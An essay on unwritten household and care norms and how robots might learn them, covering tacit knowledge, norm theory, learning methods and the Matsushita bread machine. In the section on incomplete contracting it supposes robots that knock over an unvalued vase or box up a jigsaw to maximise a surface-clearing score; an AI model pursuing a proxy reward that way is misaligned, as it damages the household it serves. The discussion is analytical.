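# Household and care norms that resist specification, and how robots might learn them

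## Tacit knowledge, household norms and three ways to teach a robot

People who clean a home, or care for someone who lives in it, work largely by unwritten expectations. Families, flatmates, cleaners and care workers share a sense of what should happen to a half-eaten dinner, or of when it is all right to walk into a bathroom. Engineers had little reason to think about these expectations when the only robot in the house was a vacuum cleaner, but someone has to teach a robot with arms things that the people around it never needed to say.

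Someone who says "clear the table" at the end of a family dinner means the dirty plates and glasses, probably the serving dishes, and certainly not the vase or the homework at the far end, though the words literally cover everything on the table. A glass with an inch of wine in it may belong to somebody who has gone to answer the phone. The leftover rice goes into a box in the fridge, and the dressed salad goes in the bin, unless the family eats it for lunch. A grandfather who eats slowly keeps his plate, and the others clear around him without seeming to hurry him. One cup is too thin for the dishwasher. Whoever moves the open letter beside the bread does not read it. The request includes none of these details, so a helper could clear the table and still get half of them wrong.

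In engineering, a specification states what a machine should do, completely enough that someone can check the machine's behaviour against it. "Clear the table" is far too incomplete for that. Adding exceptions would help for one table on one evening, but more would be needed when circumstances changed, such as when guests came.

### Norms, preferences and skills

Some of the unspoken rules at the table are norms, shared expectations about how to behave whose breach others resent or correct. In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2014) argues that people prefer to follow a norm on condition that they believe two things. One is that enough others in their group follow it, and the other is that enough others think people ought to follow it and may punish a breach, if only with ridicule or gossip. If people lose those beliefs, they may stop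 following the norm. Leaving the slow eater's plate alone is one such norm. Anyone who takes it too soon gets a disapproving look, but the expectation would lapse in a family where everybody took plates early and nobody minded.

A preference is what one person would rather have, whether or not anyone else expects it. For example, the mother of this family might like her coffee mug to stay by her chair until evening. A thought experiment from Bicchieri shows how preferences differ from norms. A sole survivor wanders an empty earth, where a broken chair still exists but norms do not, because nobody else is left to hold the beliefs that make them up. The survivor could still have preferences, such as liking a mug to stay by the chair.

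A bodily skill, such as knowing how hard to grip a wet glass, is held in trained movement and touch, and it too would remain if the other people were gone. It differs in how it fails, because someone who drops the glass may have known perfectly well what everyone wanted. The family will probably forgive the clumsiness sooner than it forgives a snatched plate.

The same act can move from one class to another. Leaving the mother's mug unwashed began as one person's preference, but it has become a norm of the house once the family scolds a guest for washing it. Fork placement is harder to classify. Bicchieri counts putting the fork to the left of the plate as a convention, a habit that people keep up because others do and because it suits them to match. Someone who breaks it alone mostly inconveniences themselves. Yet by her test, a family has a norm if the grandmother corrects every misplaced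 fork and all the members believe they ought to get it right. A photograph of the table would not show whether the family follows a convention or a norm, because the difference lies in what people believe about one another.

### Knowing more than one can tell

If people were asked to write out their household norms, they could state some of them easily. Anyone can say that the thin cup stays out of the dishwasher, once the question comes up. Much of the rest would be hard to put into words, for reasons that two philosophers worked out in the mid-twentieth century.

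Michael Polanyi's *Tacit Knowing* (1962) takes skills as a striking example of knowledge that people can't explain. A cyclist knows how to stay upright and a swimmer how to stay afloat, but neither can say how they do it. His best-known statement of the idea, from a later book, is that "we can know more than we can tell". Tacit knowledge is what people know how to do or judge without having put it into words. The sociologist Harry Collins later sorted it into three kinds, according to what keeps it from being told. Polanyi explained tacit knowledge by how people direct their attention. They can describe what they attend to directly, he argued, but are unsure or ignorant of what they rely on while attending to something else. Someone carrying six stacked plates through a doorway watches the stack and the door frame while relying on the pressure in their fingertips, and is likely to drop the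 plates if they stop to study that pressure.

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945) had already drawn a related distinction between knowing that something is so, for instance that wet glass is slippery, and knowing how to do something, such as drying a glass. Kremer, in *Ryle's "Intellectualist Legend" in Historical Context*, quotes Ryle's complaint that philosophers had not done justice to this distinction, though it was familiar to everybody. Ryle rejected the view that acting intelligently means considering the right principles and then applying them, so that knowing how to cook would amount to knowing recipes. On his account, as The Philosophers' Magazine summarises it, a recipe's principles describe what people who can cook already do.

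Ryle supported this with a regress argument. Considering a principle is itself something people do well or badly. If every intelligent act required first considering the right principle, that consideration would require an earlier one, and so on, so nobody could ever begin a task such as washing the dishes. Ryle also pointed out that no set of truths would immediately turn a stupid player of a game into a clever one.

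Philosophers have since disputed the regress argument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reviews the debate. Carl Ginet replied that people can use facts without first contemplating them. Someone who turns a knob to leave a room shows that they know it opens the door, even if they never formulate that thought. If using a fact takes no prior contemplation, the regress never starts. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued that knowing how is a kind of knowing facts. On their view, to know how to do a task is to know, of some way of doing it, that it is a way to do it. In the standard objection, an instructor at a pool points at a swimmer and tells a learner that this is a way the learner could swim too. The learner correctly believes this but would still drown. Many defenders answer that the learner has the fact in the wrong form and needs to grasp it practically.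 Critics find "practically" obscure, or suspect that it presupposes the know-how it is supposed to explain. Carlotta Pavese has tried to make it precise by comparison with a computer program, which breaks a task down into the smallest operations that a given system can already carry out.

A robot builder doesn't need to settle that dispute, because both camps agree that being told facts about swimming isn't enough to make someone able to swim. Pavese's comparison is still useful because it suggests why short instructions work so well between adults. "Scrape, stack, rinse" is a usable program for someone who can already do each step, but if a machine can't, somebody still has to work out how to make it do each one.

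### Polanyi's paradox and the home

Programmers met the same difficulty. To automate a job in the traditional way, someone has to write down every step and exception, which is impossible if nobody can explain how the job is done. The economist David Autor named this problem "Polanyi's paradox" in 2014 and used it to explain which jobs computers had taken over. Routine office work and repetitive production follow steps that people can state. Cleaning and personal service require adapting to whatever turns up, recognising things by sight and dealing with people, and humans still did most of that work.

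There are ways around the paradox. The writer Nicholas Carr argued in the same year that a machine need not work as a person does, so long as the result is right. A dishwasher doesn't wash plates the way a person does, but it gets them clean. This approach is less useful for household norms, because the result is as hard to specify as the method. A stranger can tell whether a plate is clean, but whether someone has cleared the table properly depends on expectations that nobody has stated.

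Engineers can also arrange a robot's surroundings so that it has little left to judge. *Why household robot servants are a lot harder to build* (Ayonga Hereid, 2022) described how this works in warehouses and on assembly lines, where tasks follow a strict order and printed codes can mark where things are. A robotic kitchen was already on the market, but it needed every pan and food container in its set place and no people in the way. Homes rarely meet these conditions. Owners of robot vacuums had to do part of the adapting themselves, by picking cables off the floor before the machine could start. Hereid concluded that general-purpose home robots were still a long way off.

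That forecast was soon outdated. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), a robotics company's control program, ran mobile robots that put away dishes, made beds and wiped up spills with a sponge in homes that were not in its training data. The company called the program far from perfect and reported frequent mistakes, some of judgement and some of movement. By late 2026 the companies Figure and 1X had taken humanoid robots into private homes. Robots could now fetch, wipe and put things away in an ordinary house, though with errors, so whose mug a robot puts away, and whether it should, had become a practical question.

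### Three ways to teach a robot

Most engineers now have a program work out much of the behaviour from material that people provide, rather than trying to write out the whole procedure themselves. The main methods differ in the material they use.

In learning from demonstration, people record examples of the task. They may do the chore themselves in front of cameras. Often they use teleoperation, steering the robot from a distance, so that the recording already consists of the robot's own camera images and joint movements. A computer then uses the recordings to train a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. It repeatedly gives the network a recorded image, compares the network's movement with the one the person made, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the difference. In a kitchen, the trained network takes a new camera image and produces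 the movement that a demonstrator would probably have made there. Variety in the recordings matters a good deal. Physical Intelligence found that after training in about 100 different environments, its program did nearly as well in a new place as a version trained in that place.

The attraction of demonstration is that nobody has to put the skill into words. Someone who cannot explain how to pick up a plate can still do it two hundred times. But a recording holds only what the equipment captured, and touch is hard to capture. Hereid noted that robot hands lacked the force feedback that people are born with. Prohibitions are also hard to demonstrate, because a norm against doing something leaves little behaviour to observe. Bicchieri observes that people notice some deeply held norms only when someone breaks them. A thousand recordings in which nobody reads the letter by the bread are equally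 consistent with a rule against reading it and with nobody having been curious.

Preference learning infers what a person wants from their choices. The person may compare two outcomes, correct something the robot has done, or have already arranged their home in a way that shows what they like. From these choices a program estimates a reward function, a formula that scores outcomes, and the robot picks the action whose expected outcome scores highest. Suppose the program shows the mother two pictures of a cleared table, one bare and one with her mug and a newspaper still on it, and she picks the second. The program changes the formula so that the second picture scores higher than the first. Her choice could mean that she wants the mug there, wants the newspaper there, or dislikes bare tables. Showing her a third picture with only the mug would help to distinguish these possibilities. If the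 robot later puts the mug in the sink and she moves it back beside her chair, that counts as another comparison, between what the robot did and what she preferred.

A score of this kind specifies what the robot should aim for, but the robot still needs another source for how to grip the mug. A score based on one person's answers also reflects only that person's preferences, which may be right for a mug and wrong for the grandfather's plate. And people's choices do not always show what they like. Bicchieri describes groups in which everyone follows a norm that nearly everyone privately dislikes, because each member takes the others' conformity for approval. A family might clear the table as soon as the meal ends even though every one of them would rather sit and talk. A robot that learned from their habits would clear the plates immediately, while one that questioned them separately might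 leave the plates, and someone would probably scold it.

Language instruction is the most familiar method because people already use it with each other. Someone tells the robot in ordinary words what to do or which rules to keep. The robot has to turn the sentence into steps and the steps into motion. In many recent robots, both are done by a single vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. When told to clean a bedroom, π0.5 first produces a short step in text, such as "pick up the pillow", and then the joint movements for the next second, in fifty small increments. Its training mixed the methods and included demonstrations by robots, pictures and text from the web, and sessions in which a person talked a robot through a long task step by step.

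The web material supplied some of what the instructions left out. In one test, the robot had to move particular objects into a drawer, including kinds of object that were not in its robot recordings. The full program scored 94 per cent, and a version trained without the web material scored 74. A program can plausibly learn from the web what most homes have in common, such as that dirty clothes go in a hamper and not on the bed. The web has no information about which mug stays by which chair in a particular home, so someone who lives there has to think to tell the robot.

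Even when someone states a rule, the robot still has to learn how to apply it. Ryle held that knowing a rule is itself a case of knowing how, "realized in performances which conform to the rule" and not in reciting it. If the family tells the robot never to take a plate until the person has finished, the robot can repeat the rule perfectly, but to follow it the robot must recognise that the grandfather, who has put down his fork and is looking out of the window, is only resting.

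## Four kinds of unwritten expectation in housework and care

*Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (Harry Collins, 2010) divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds. The division is useful for housework because it separates what a family could tell a robot, if somebody asked the right question, from what the robot would have to learn some other way. A cup's owner can explain in one sentence that it is too thin for the dishwasher, but no sentence can convey how to recognise that a slow eater is only resting.

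### Collins's three kinds

Relational tacit knowledge goes unsaid because of how people happen to deal with one another. Collins, replying to reviewers in *Tradition & Discovery* (2011), wrote that it is tacit "for no deep reason". *Troubling the Tacit* (Amidon, 2022) lists Collins's varieties of it, all of which occur in homes. A family may conceal something, such as why nobody opens a certain drawer when an aunt visits. Some facts require pointing as well as words, such as which of six hooks is for the dog's towel. A host may wrongly assume that a visitor already knows the bathroom door sticks, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences". People also fail to recognise some of what they know. Someone who has lived with a badly hung drawer for ten years lifts it slightly on every pull, but would tell a newcomer only to open it.

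Amidon came across unrecognised knowledge while filming firefighters. During a practice search of a building, the crew kept stopping for 5 to 30 seconds. When they watched the footage without sound, they could not explain the stops and remembered moving the whole time. Once Amidon added the sound, they easily explained that they had stopped whenever their commander came on the radio, because they could not hear over their own noise. A robot trained on the silent video would have learned to pause, but not that the crew paused to hear the radio.

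Expectations of this sort are unstated facts: people could easily put them into words, but nobody has thought to. (Secrets fit the label loosely, since someone has thought about them and decided to keep quiet.)

Somatic tacit knowledge goes unsaid because of the way human bodies and brains work. Polanyi's cyclist can't explain how to balance because practice has settled the ability in nerves and muscles. Collins does not regard this as a permanent barrier. Polanyi had given a formula for staying upright, in which a rider who tips by an angle α at speed v should steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α. No cyclist could use the formula while riding, but *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes Collins's suggestion that a robot with much faster reactions might. The same applies to bodily skills in housework. An engineer can in principle measure the grip force that stops a wet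 glass from slipping, even though the person drying it could never report the number.

*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that Collins classifies tasks rather than people's knowledge of them. Whether a typist knows the keyboard tacitly should depend on the typist, not on whether somebody elsewhere has built a typing machine. The objection seems right as philosophy. But a classification of tasks suits robot builders well, because they want to find out whether a machine can do the job in a different way than a person does.

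Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group and changes with the situation. In Collins's example, changing gear is much the same in every country, but the way drivers get through a busy junction varies, and they learn the local way by driving among locals. Stephen Henry, a physician who reviewed the book for the Polanyi Society, described a patient who liked her doctor because he was much kinder than the last one. She could say that he was kind, but nobody could write a general formula for kindness in a doctor. In a home, collective tacit knowledge is the shared judgement of what is clean, tidy, rude or considerate, which people pick up by living among others.

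Collins holds that people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but not collective knowledge, "as far as we can foresee". Henry went further and argued that a machine probably could not reliably identify a rash that changed its shape and place on the body. Neural networks trained on labelled photographs have since learned to classify many skin conditions, though nobody wrote down what each one looks like. Their success shows that a machine can sometimes learn what people cannot state, but it doesn't refute Collins, whose claim concerns what people can make explicit. Children learn collective knowledge without anyone stating it. Whether training on recordings and text can substitute for growing up among people remains an open question, and Collins has since extended his argument to language models.

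The three kinds usually occur together and feel the same to the person who has them, which Collins thinks is why nobody had distinguished them before. Even his master baker combines movements that a machine can copy with a sense of what makes an acceptable loaf, which a machine can't copy. The amount of each kind is also hard to estimate. In a study by Henry, doctors and patients watched videos of their own consultations and described what they had been thinking. Most of their comments were about things they had merely failed to notice, which Henry counted as relational. This is weak evidence that questioning a family and writing down the answers would work, because interviews collect only what people manage to say and so will always make the sayable kind look large.

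### Agreement in the moment

All three of Collins's kinds of tacit knowledge exist before a task begins. The family already knows about the cup, the person doing the task has already learned the grip, and the neighbours already have their idea of a tidy kitchen. This report adds a fourth kind, agreement in the moment, for expectations in care that two people settle between them while the task is under way. Scholars of care describe many examples of it, but they did not propose it as a kind of tacit knowledge.

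Julia Twigg's *Bathing* (2000) studies older and disabled people who had help with washing at home. The person in the bath is in their own home, but they are naked in front of a dressed helper they may barely know. Ordinary manners give little guidance, because adults rarely wash near-strangers. Suppose a helper washes a woman's back, then offers her the flannel. If she takes it, she means to do the rest herself. If she doesn't, the helper carries on, and by the following week both may treat that as their routine. A care plan could record the arrangement, but they will have to settle it again on a day when her shoulder hurts.

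*Care in Practice* (2010), edited by Annemarie Mol, Ingunn Moser and Jeannette Pols, calls such work "tinkering". Carers try something, watch how the person responds, and adjust, often when several good aims conflict. A man with dementia should eat enough and also be able to enjoy lunch without somebody hovering over him, but on a bad day he may not get both. The book treats this constant adjustment as part of good care, though a manager might see it as a sign of a poor plan.

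Patricia Benner's *From Novice to Expert* (1984) describes how nurses become skilled. Benner applied Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's five-stage model of skill to nursing, using nurses' accounts of their own cases. Novices follow rules that require no experience, such as a schedule for taking a patient's temperature. Experts see that a patient is getting worse, but may struggle to justify this to a doctor. Amidon reports Collins's complaint that the Dreyfus model moves from changing gears to driving in traffic as if both were the same kind of skill. The complaint also applies to nursing. Finding a vein and sensing that a frightened patient wants silence may both come with years on the ward, but a robot that had learned to find veins would be no closer to understanding when a patient wants silence.

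The border between agreement in the moment and shared judgement is not sharp, since two people from different places might misread each other over the flannel. But the distinction is useful in practice, because a robot could know the local manners and this woman's habits perfectly and still not know what she wants today. She may not decide until the helper holds out the flannel.

### Dirt, planning and lodgers

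What counts as dirt depends on shared judgement. In *Purity and Danger* (1966), the anthropologist Mary Douglas defined dirt as "matter out of place". She pointed out that shoes are not dirty in themselves, but it is dirty to put them on the dining table. A robot's camera can detect gravy, but to know when gravy is dirt, the robot must know that it belongs on a plate during dinner, never belongs on the tablecloth, and stops belonging on the plate at some point once everybody has finished. Households differ on what belongs where. Some families are disgusted by a dog's bowl on the kitchen counter, while others find it normal, even when the bowl is equally clean.

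Much of housework consists of noticing things. The sociologist Allison Daminger interviewed both partners in 35 couples for *The Cognitive Dimension of Household Labor* (2019) and divided their mental work into anticipating needs, identifying ways to meet them, deciding, and monitoring the result. Women did more of this work overall, especially the anticipating and monitoring, while couples were more likely to share the decisions. A robot that waits for instructions may take over the wiping, but it leaves the noticing to whoever did it before and gives that person a machine to monitor as well. That person probably also knows most of the household's unstated facts, so an engineer who questions only the other partner may miss many of them.

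People also answer to others for the state of their homes. *Harold Garfinkel and Ethnomethodology* (2003), a set of lecture notes from the University of Regina, summarises Candace West and Sarah Fenstermaker's argument that husbands and wives show what they take men and women to be by doing a chore or leaving it, and do not divide chores by skill or efficiency. One father who took his young children out was told how good it was to see fathers doing this. It seems likely, then, that if a robot leaves the bathroom dirty, some visitors will blame the wife rather than the robot.

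The sociologist Harold Garfinkel exposed expectations like these by having people break them. In his best-known exercise, students behaved like lodgers in their family homes. Harvey (2012) recounts in *Researching the Real World* that they were to do this for between 15 minutes and an hour, using formal address, avoiding personal matters and speaking only when spoken to. Nine of the 49 students did not carry it out. Jarske (2016) explains in *Social Beings and Social Actions* that some were afraid to try and that others' families took it as a joke.

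Most of the other families were bewildered, and many became angry. One student, who had been eating snacks from the fridge for years without asking, asked his mother in front of her friends whether she minded if he had one. She was acutely embarrassed. Another mother shrieked at a daughter who spoke only when spoken to. Relatives guessed that the student was ill, was working too hard, or had quarrelled with a fiancée. One father followed his son to the bedroom to say that he looked unwell and should find a job with earlier hours. When the son thanked him for his consideration and asked for privacy, the father told him to treat his mother decently or move out. Nearly all the students felt little guilt at the time, and several got angry in return. Families calmed down when they heard the explanation, but few were amused, and one sister objected that they weren't rats.

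This is weak evidence by the standards of an ordinary experiment, because the students reported on their own families and there was no comparison group. Harvey notes that Garfinkel wanted to reveal what people take for granted and was not testing for causes. Still, a polite question about a snack would probably not upset anyone unless the family had firm expectations that they had never needed to state.

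The instructions that Garfinkel gave his students would fit in a manual for a household robot. The same conduct would have pleased everyone if it had come from a paying lodger. The rules of politeness therefore depend on the relationship between the people involved, and nobody has yet settled what a robot's place in a family is. Jarske argues that the relatives were angry because they assumed the student knew how to behave and had chosen not to. Owners may be more patient with a robot that asks permission to open the fridge, at least at first, because few would think it was snubbing them.

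### Why a longer list of rules does not finish the job

Writing down more of the expectations would still leave questions about what they mean. In another of Garfinkel's exercises, students asked people to clarify ordinary remarks. Jarske reproduces the report of a wife whose husband asked if she had dropped off his shirts. She asked which shirts he meant and said that "dropping off" could mean leaving them at the cleaners or the laundromat, giving them to charity, or throwing them out. Her husband could have answered, but each answer would have raised another question, such as which laundromat he meant, or whether leaving the bag at the door counted if the place was shut.

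An assumption that Garfinkel called the et cetera clause normally prevents such conversations. Whoever gives or accepts an instruction assumes that both parties will deal sensibly with whatever it leaves out. Burns (2025), in *Sacks and Garfinkel, Early On*, traces the idea through a recorded conversation from the early 1960s between Garfinkel and his fellow sociologist Harvey Sacks. Sacks had argued in print that anyone can extend a description indefinitely, so a reader may treat any description as nearly complete or far from complete. By that argument, the same is true of a household rulebook, whether it has ten entries or a thousand.

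But the husband got his answer by treating the matter as a game and breaking his question into steps that needed only a yes or a no. Had she seen the dirty shirts on the kitchenette? Had she picked them up, put them in the car and left them at the laundry, all on that Friday? She could find no way to complicate these questions and said yes each time. His success depended on her knowing what a laundry was for, but people can evidently specify enough for one occasion, which is often all a chore requires. The et cetera problem is most serious for someone who wants to write the rules once, at the factory, for every home.

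In Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), someone asks another person to show the children a game, and that person teaches them to gamble with dice. "I didn't mean that sort of game," says the first. Wittgenstein asks whether the speaker must have thought of excluding dice when giving the order. The complaint seems fair even if the speaker hadn't. Questioning parents in advance would not reliably uncover a rule against dice, because they may not have thought of it until somebody broke it.

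Wittgenstein's more famous example concerns a pupil who learns to add two. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6 and so on correctly up to 1000, then continues with 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher protests, the pupil insists that this is going on in the same way. The teacher can offer a second rule to explain how to apply the first, but the pupil could apply that one strangely too. If following a rule always required another rule for interpreting it, nobody could ever follow one. Wittgenstein concluded that people must be able to grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that they show this grasp in what they do as members of a common practice. Ryle's regress concerned one person who has to think before acting, while Wittgenstein's example raises the worry that two people can agree on every word of a rule and only later discover that they were following different ones. A family that tells a robot to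 put leftovers in the fridge could discover this when the robot saves a toddler's chewed crusts.

In the conversation that Burns describes, Garfinkel said that Wittgenstein's remarks were illuminating but left him to work out how anyone follows an instruction on a real occasion. Sacks studied recordings of ordinary talk and found regular patterns, for instance in how speakers take turns. His work is more encouraging for robotics than Wittgenstein's philosophy is, because it suggests that a practice nobody could derive from rules may still be regular enough for a machine to learn from examples.

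*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, compares a robot's reward function with a contract. Economists call a contract incomplete if it fails to settle what the parties should do in every situation. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because people can't foresee everything, can't afford to write down everything they foresee, and can't always prove to a court what happened. Designers of reward functions face much the same limits. Suppose a robot earns its reward by carrying boxes across a room, and a vase stands in the way. The reward function gives vases no value, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker would walk around the vase, even though the worker's contract doesn't mention vases either.

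The worker fills the gap in the contract by knowing what the employer would say, what other people would think, and what a court would read into the job. A family that hires a cleaner relies on this knowledge without noticing. If it buys a robot instead, it gets something like a contract without the social norms and institutions that normally fill it in. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that robots will need some way to consult a community's norms as the worker does. But the worker also has a reason to consult them, because careless workers may lose their jobs, and a designer would have to give the robot a substitute for that reason.

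Economists have also found that rewarding what is easy to measure draws effort away from what is not, and the same could happen with a household robot. If its designer scores it on how clear the surfaces are, it will put someone's half-finished jigsaw back in the box. The designer can add a penalty for breaking up jigsaws, but that penalty won't stop the robot from clearing away the seedlings on the windowsill.

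### If know-how is knowledge of facts

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson would question the contrast behind much of this, because they count know-how as knowledge of facts. In *Knowing How* (2001), they argue from grammar. "She knows how to fold a fitted sheet" has the same form as "she knows where to put it", which clearly reports knowledge of a fact, so they see no reason to treat the first sentence differently. They also separate know-how from ability, since a pianist who has lost both arms still knows how to play. Collins wrote in his Polanyi Society reply that the puzzle about know-how arises because philosophers start from a definition of knowledge rooted in the explicit, and that it would disappear if they began with knowing how to do things.

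If Stanley and Williamson are right, demonstrations and sentences both convey facts. Someone who folds a sheet in front of a camera shows that *this* is a way to fold it, and an engineer training a robot has no reason in principle to treat such recordings differently from written instructions. The pianist example is also useful, because a robot that drops plates may lack suitable hands rather than knowledge, and more lessons won't fix its hands. But their view doesn't make the fact about folding easier to supply, because somebody still has to record the movement that "this" refers to, including the forces. Shared judgement is no easier to supply. It may be a fact, at a quarter past ten, that now is the time to clear the table, but the people sitting there grasp it by looking around, and no engineer could have written it down that morning.

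### Clearing up after guests

Suppose eight people have finished dinner. One guest brought a pie, and the host's father, who has a tremor, is still drinking his tea. Someone starts to clear up. The table lists twelve of the expectations that apply, sorted by kind.

| Expectation | Kind | Why nobody says it | How a breach would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pie dish goes home with the guest who brought it | Unstated fact | The hosts assume everyone saw who carried it in | The guest rings a few days later to ask for it |
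| The wooden salad bowl stays out of the dishwasher | Unstated fact | Only its owner ever washes it | It cracks, perhaps after several washes |
| The dishwasher door needs a slight lift before it will latch | Unstated fact | The family does this without noticing | The plates are still dirty in the morning |
| The father's pill box goes in a cupboard before guests come into the kitchen | Unstated fact | The family is keeping his illness private | A guest reads the label and looks away |
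| Four wine glasses travel in one hand without touching | Bodily skill | The fingers adjust faster than anyone can describe | Broken glass, at once |
| Burnt cheese comes off the dish without scratching the enamel | Bodily skill | The right pressure is a matter of feel | A scratch, or a rough patch under the thumb |
| Crumbs go into a cupped palm and not into a guest's lap | Bodily skill | Both hands learned the movement together | The guest stands up and brushes off her skirt |
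| Clearing starts when the talk allows it | Shared judgement | The right time depends on the company and the mood | Guests stop talking and look for their coats |
| The kitchen gets clean enough for tonight | Shared judgement | "Enough" changes with the hour and with who is watching | The host quietly wipes the counter again |
| A guest who offers to help hears a refusal or two before a yes | Shared judgement | Explaining the custom would spoil the courtesy | The guest feels put to work, or shut out |
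| One person washes and the other dries | Agreement in the moment | Someone picks up a tea towel and that settles it | Two hands reach for the same plate |
| The father gets help with his cup only if he wants it this time | Agreement in the moment | He may not know until the cup is in front of him | He pulls the cup back, or stops drinking |

Each of these kinds can include both norms and preferences. The pie dish and the salad bowl both involve unstated facts, but returning the dish is a norm among most people who bring each other pies, while the rule about the bowl may be only its owner's preference. An expectation can also change kind. If the host says the pans can wait until morning, part of the judgement about what is clean enough becomes a fact that anyone can act on. Several rows mix kinds. For example, steadying the father's cup takes both a light touch and his consent.

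The last column matters most for a robot that learns from its mistakes. Broken glass is immediate and obvious, and a camera or microphone can detect it. The cracked bowl is just as obvious, but the crack may appear weeks after the wash that started it, when nobody can say which helper was responsible. If the robot starts clearing at a bad time, the only sign may be a pause in the conversation. Guests are usually too polite to complain, and the host may quietly wipe the counter again after the robot has returned to its charger.

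## The home bread machine and the baker's skill

The Japanese company Matsushita (now Panasonic) launched an automatic bread maker in 1987, automating one of the more skilled household jobs long before anyone sold a humanoid robot. Its engineers had failed to produce a decent loaf, and a member of the team had gone to learn from a hotel baker. Management writers often cite the machine as proof that a company can build a craftsman's unspoken knowledge into a product. Several sociologists and philosophers who re-examined the case think the machine contains very little of what the baker knew. Neither side disputes that people were happy to eat the bread.

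### From the hotel kitchen to the propeller

*The Knowledge-Creating Company*, by the management scholars Nonaka and Takeuchi (1995), gives the fullest account. In 1973 Matsushita sold an oven that let dough rise and then baked it, but its attempts to make one that also kneaded had failed. When a new project began in 1984, its leader, Masao Torikoshi, wrote down seven requirements. The machine had to knead, ferment and bake by itself, use ordinary ingredients, have bread ready in the morning, work at any room temperature and cost between 30,000 and 40,000 yen. The bread had to have a good shape and taste better than a mass-produced loaf. Most of these requirements could be checked with a clock, a thermometer and a price list. Judging shape and taste takes someone who knows what good bread is like, so even the specification depended on shared judgement.

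The first prototype burned the crust and left the middle raw. The team found many possible causes. Customers expected a square loaf, but dough is easier to knead in a round container. Eastern and western Japan have different mains frequencies, which changed the speed of the motor. Dough ferments best at 27 or 28°C, but temperatures around the country ranged from 5 to 35°C. The same dough might turn sour in one home and fail to rise in another. Brands of flour and yeast also behaved differently.

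Kneading was the hardest part. The team X-rayed dough from a master baker alongside dough from the machine and learned nothing useful. Ikuko Tanaka, who led software development, then suggested training with the head baker of the Osaka International Hotel, which was known for the best bread in the city. At first her loaves were quite unlike his, though they used the same ingredients, and neither could explain why. One day she noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. Engineers also went to the hotel to knead, because people who had never handled dough found the movement hard to understand.

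Tanaka was not an engineer and could not write a mechanical specification. She gave the engineers a phrase, "twisting stretch", and told them to make the machine's propeller move faster or more strongly. For months, they adjusted it and she responded. Eventually they put ribs inside the dough case. The ribs held the dough back while the propeller turned, which stretched it much as the baker's hands had, though nothing in the machine moved like hands. By November 1985 the bread was good. Team members and managers took the prototype home, and their spouses and children baked with it and liked the results.

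The machine was still too expensive, mainly because it needed a cooler to stop the yeast from working too early. Somebody realised that the machine could add the yeast later, as people had done before they could control the temperature. This made the cooler unnecessary and improved the bread, but delayed the launch by at least four months. The team baked more than 5,000 loaves during development. The machine went on sale for 36,000 yen, and Matsushita sold 536,000 of them in the first year.

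### Knowledge as something to convert

Nonaka and Takeuchi use the story to support a general theory that companies create knowledge by converting it between tacit and explicit forms. Tanaka's apprenticeship is their example of "socialization", in which one person learns tacit knowledge from another by watching and practising. "Externalization" makes tacit knowledge explicit, in this case as the phrase "twisting stretch" and then as the ribs. "Combination" occurred when the engineers put the phrase together with what they already knew about motors. A fourth process, "internalization", turns explicit knowledge into tacit knowledge, as when people absorb written knowledge until they can use it without thinking. On this reading, the finished machine "embodies the skills of a master baker".

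If the theory is right, a family's unwritten expectations are rules that could be written down but haven't been. A company building household robots could eventually collect them all by sending enough apprentices into enough kitchens.

### Two kinds of action

Collins and Ribeiro (2007), in *The bread-making machine*, tested this reading by making bread with and without a machine. They then compared the actions each method required, using a distinction Harry Collins had developed earlier with the philosopher Martin Kusch.

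Some actions are mimeomorphic, meaning that people want to do them the same way every time. DevelopSense, a software tester's blog, gives as examples a golf swing, filling in a form and changing gear. Anyone who copies the visible movement closely enough has more or less copied the action. Other actions are polimorphic, meaning that their right form depends on the social situation. The spelling is a pun on the Greek words for "many" and "city". Conversation is the standard example, since a remark that was welcome at one dinner may go badly at the next. Collins (2010) says in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* that only a person who understands the social context can perform a polimorphic action successfully. Copying the movements usually fails because the next situation will require different ones.

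Most chores, including baking, combine mimeomorphic and polimorphic actions. Wiping a table involves the mimeomorphic action of moving a cloth in overlapping strokes, which a machine could repeat, and the polimorphic action of deciding whether to wipe around a guest who is still eating.

Collins and Ribeiro concluded that the machine imitated only the mechanical side of a few of the baker's actions and replaced some of the others with different processes. The rest of its success came from people, who supplied what the machine and its manual lacked. A master baker doesn't need that help. They called the machine a "social prosthesis" because, like an artificial limb, it relies on people to fit it into their lives and make allowances for it.

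Applied to Matsushita's machine, their approach gives roughly the following division of labour.

| Part of the job | What the machine or manual did | What the user still had to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Ingredients | The manual replaced the baker's sense of quantities, and a ready-measured packet could replace the measuring | Whether last year's yeast was still usable, or what to do if the shop had only another kind of flour |
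| Kneading | The propeller pushed the dough against the ribs | Whether an odd noise or a dry lump meant that something had gone wrong |
| Rising | The machine released the yeast late and used a timer and a temperature sensor to control the heat | Very little, on an ordinary day |
| Baking | The heater baked the loaf and the timer ended the process | When to take the loaf out and how long to let it cool |
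| Quality | The manual offered a recipe that had worked in tests | Whether this loaf was good enough for guests, and what to change next time |
| Timing | The timer had bread ready at the hour the user chose | When people would be up, and whether they would rather have rice |

The machine and manual handled most of the baking task in the first four rows, but in the last two they depended on choices somebody else had made.

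Collins and Ribeiro also describe baking by hand as part of a "world" and the part that the machine does as a "microworld", as Mondaca (2023) explains in *La máquina de hacer pan*. Early artificial intelligence researchers used "microworld" for a model so simplified that most of what is true inside it would be false outside. Inside the bread machine, nobody interrupts, the amount of dough is always about the same, and the loaf is finished when the time runs out, whereas in a bakery a baker judges when it is finished.

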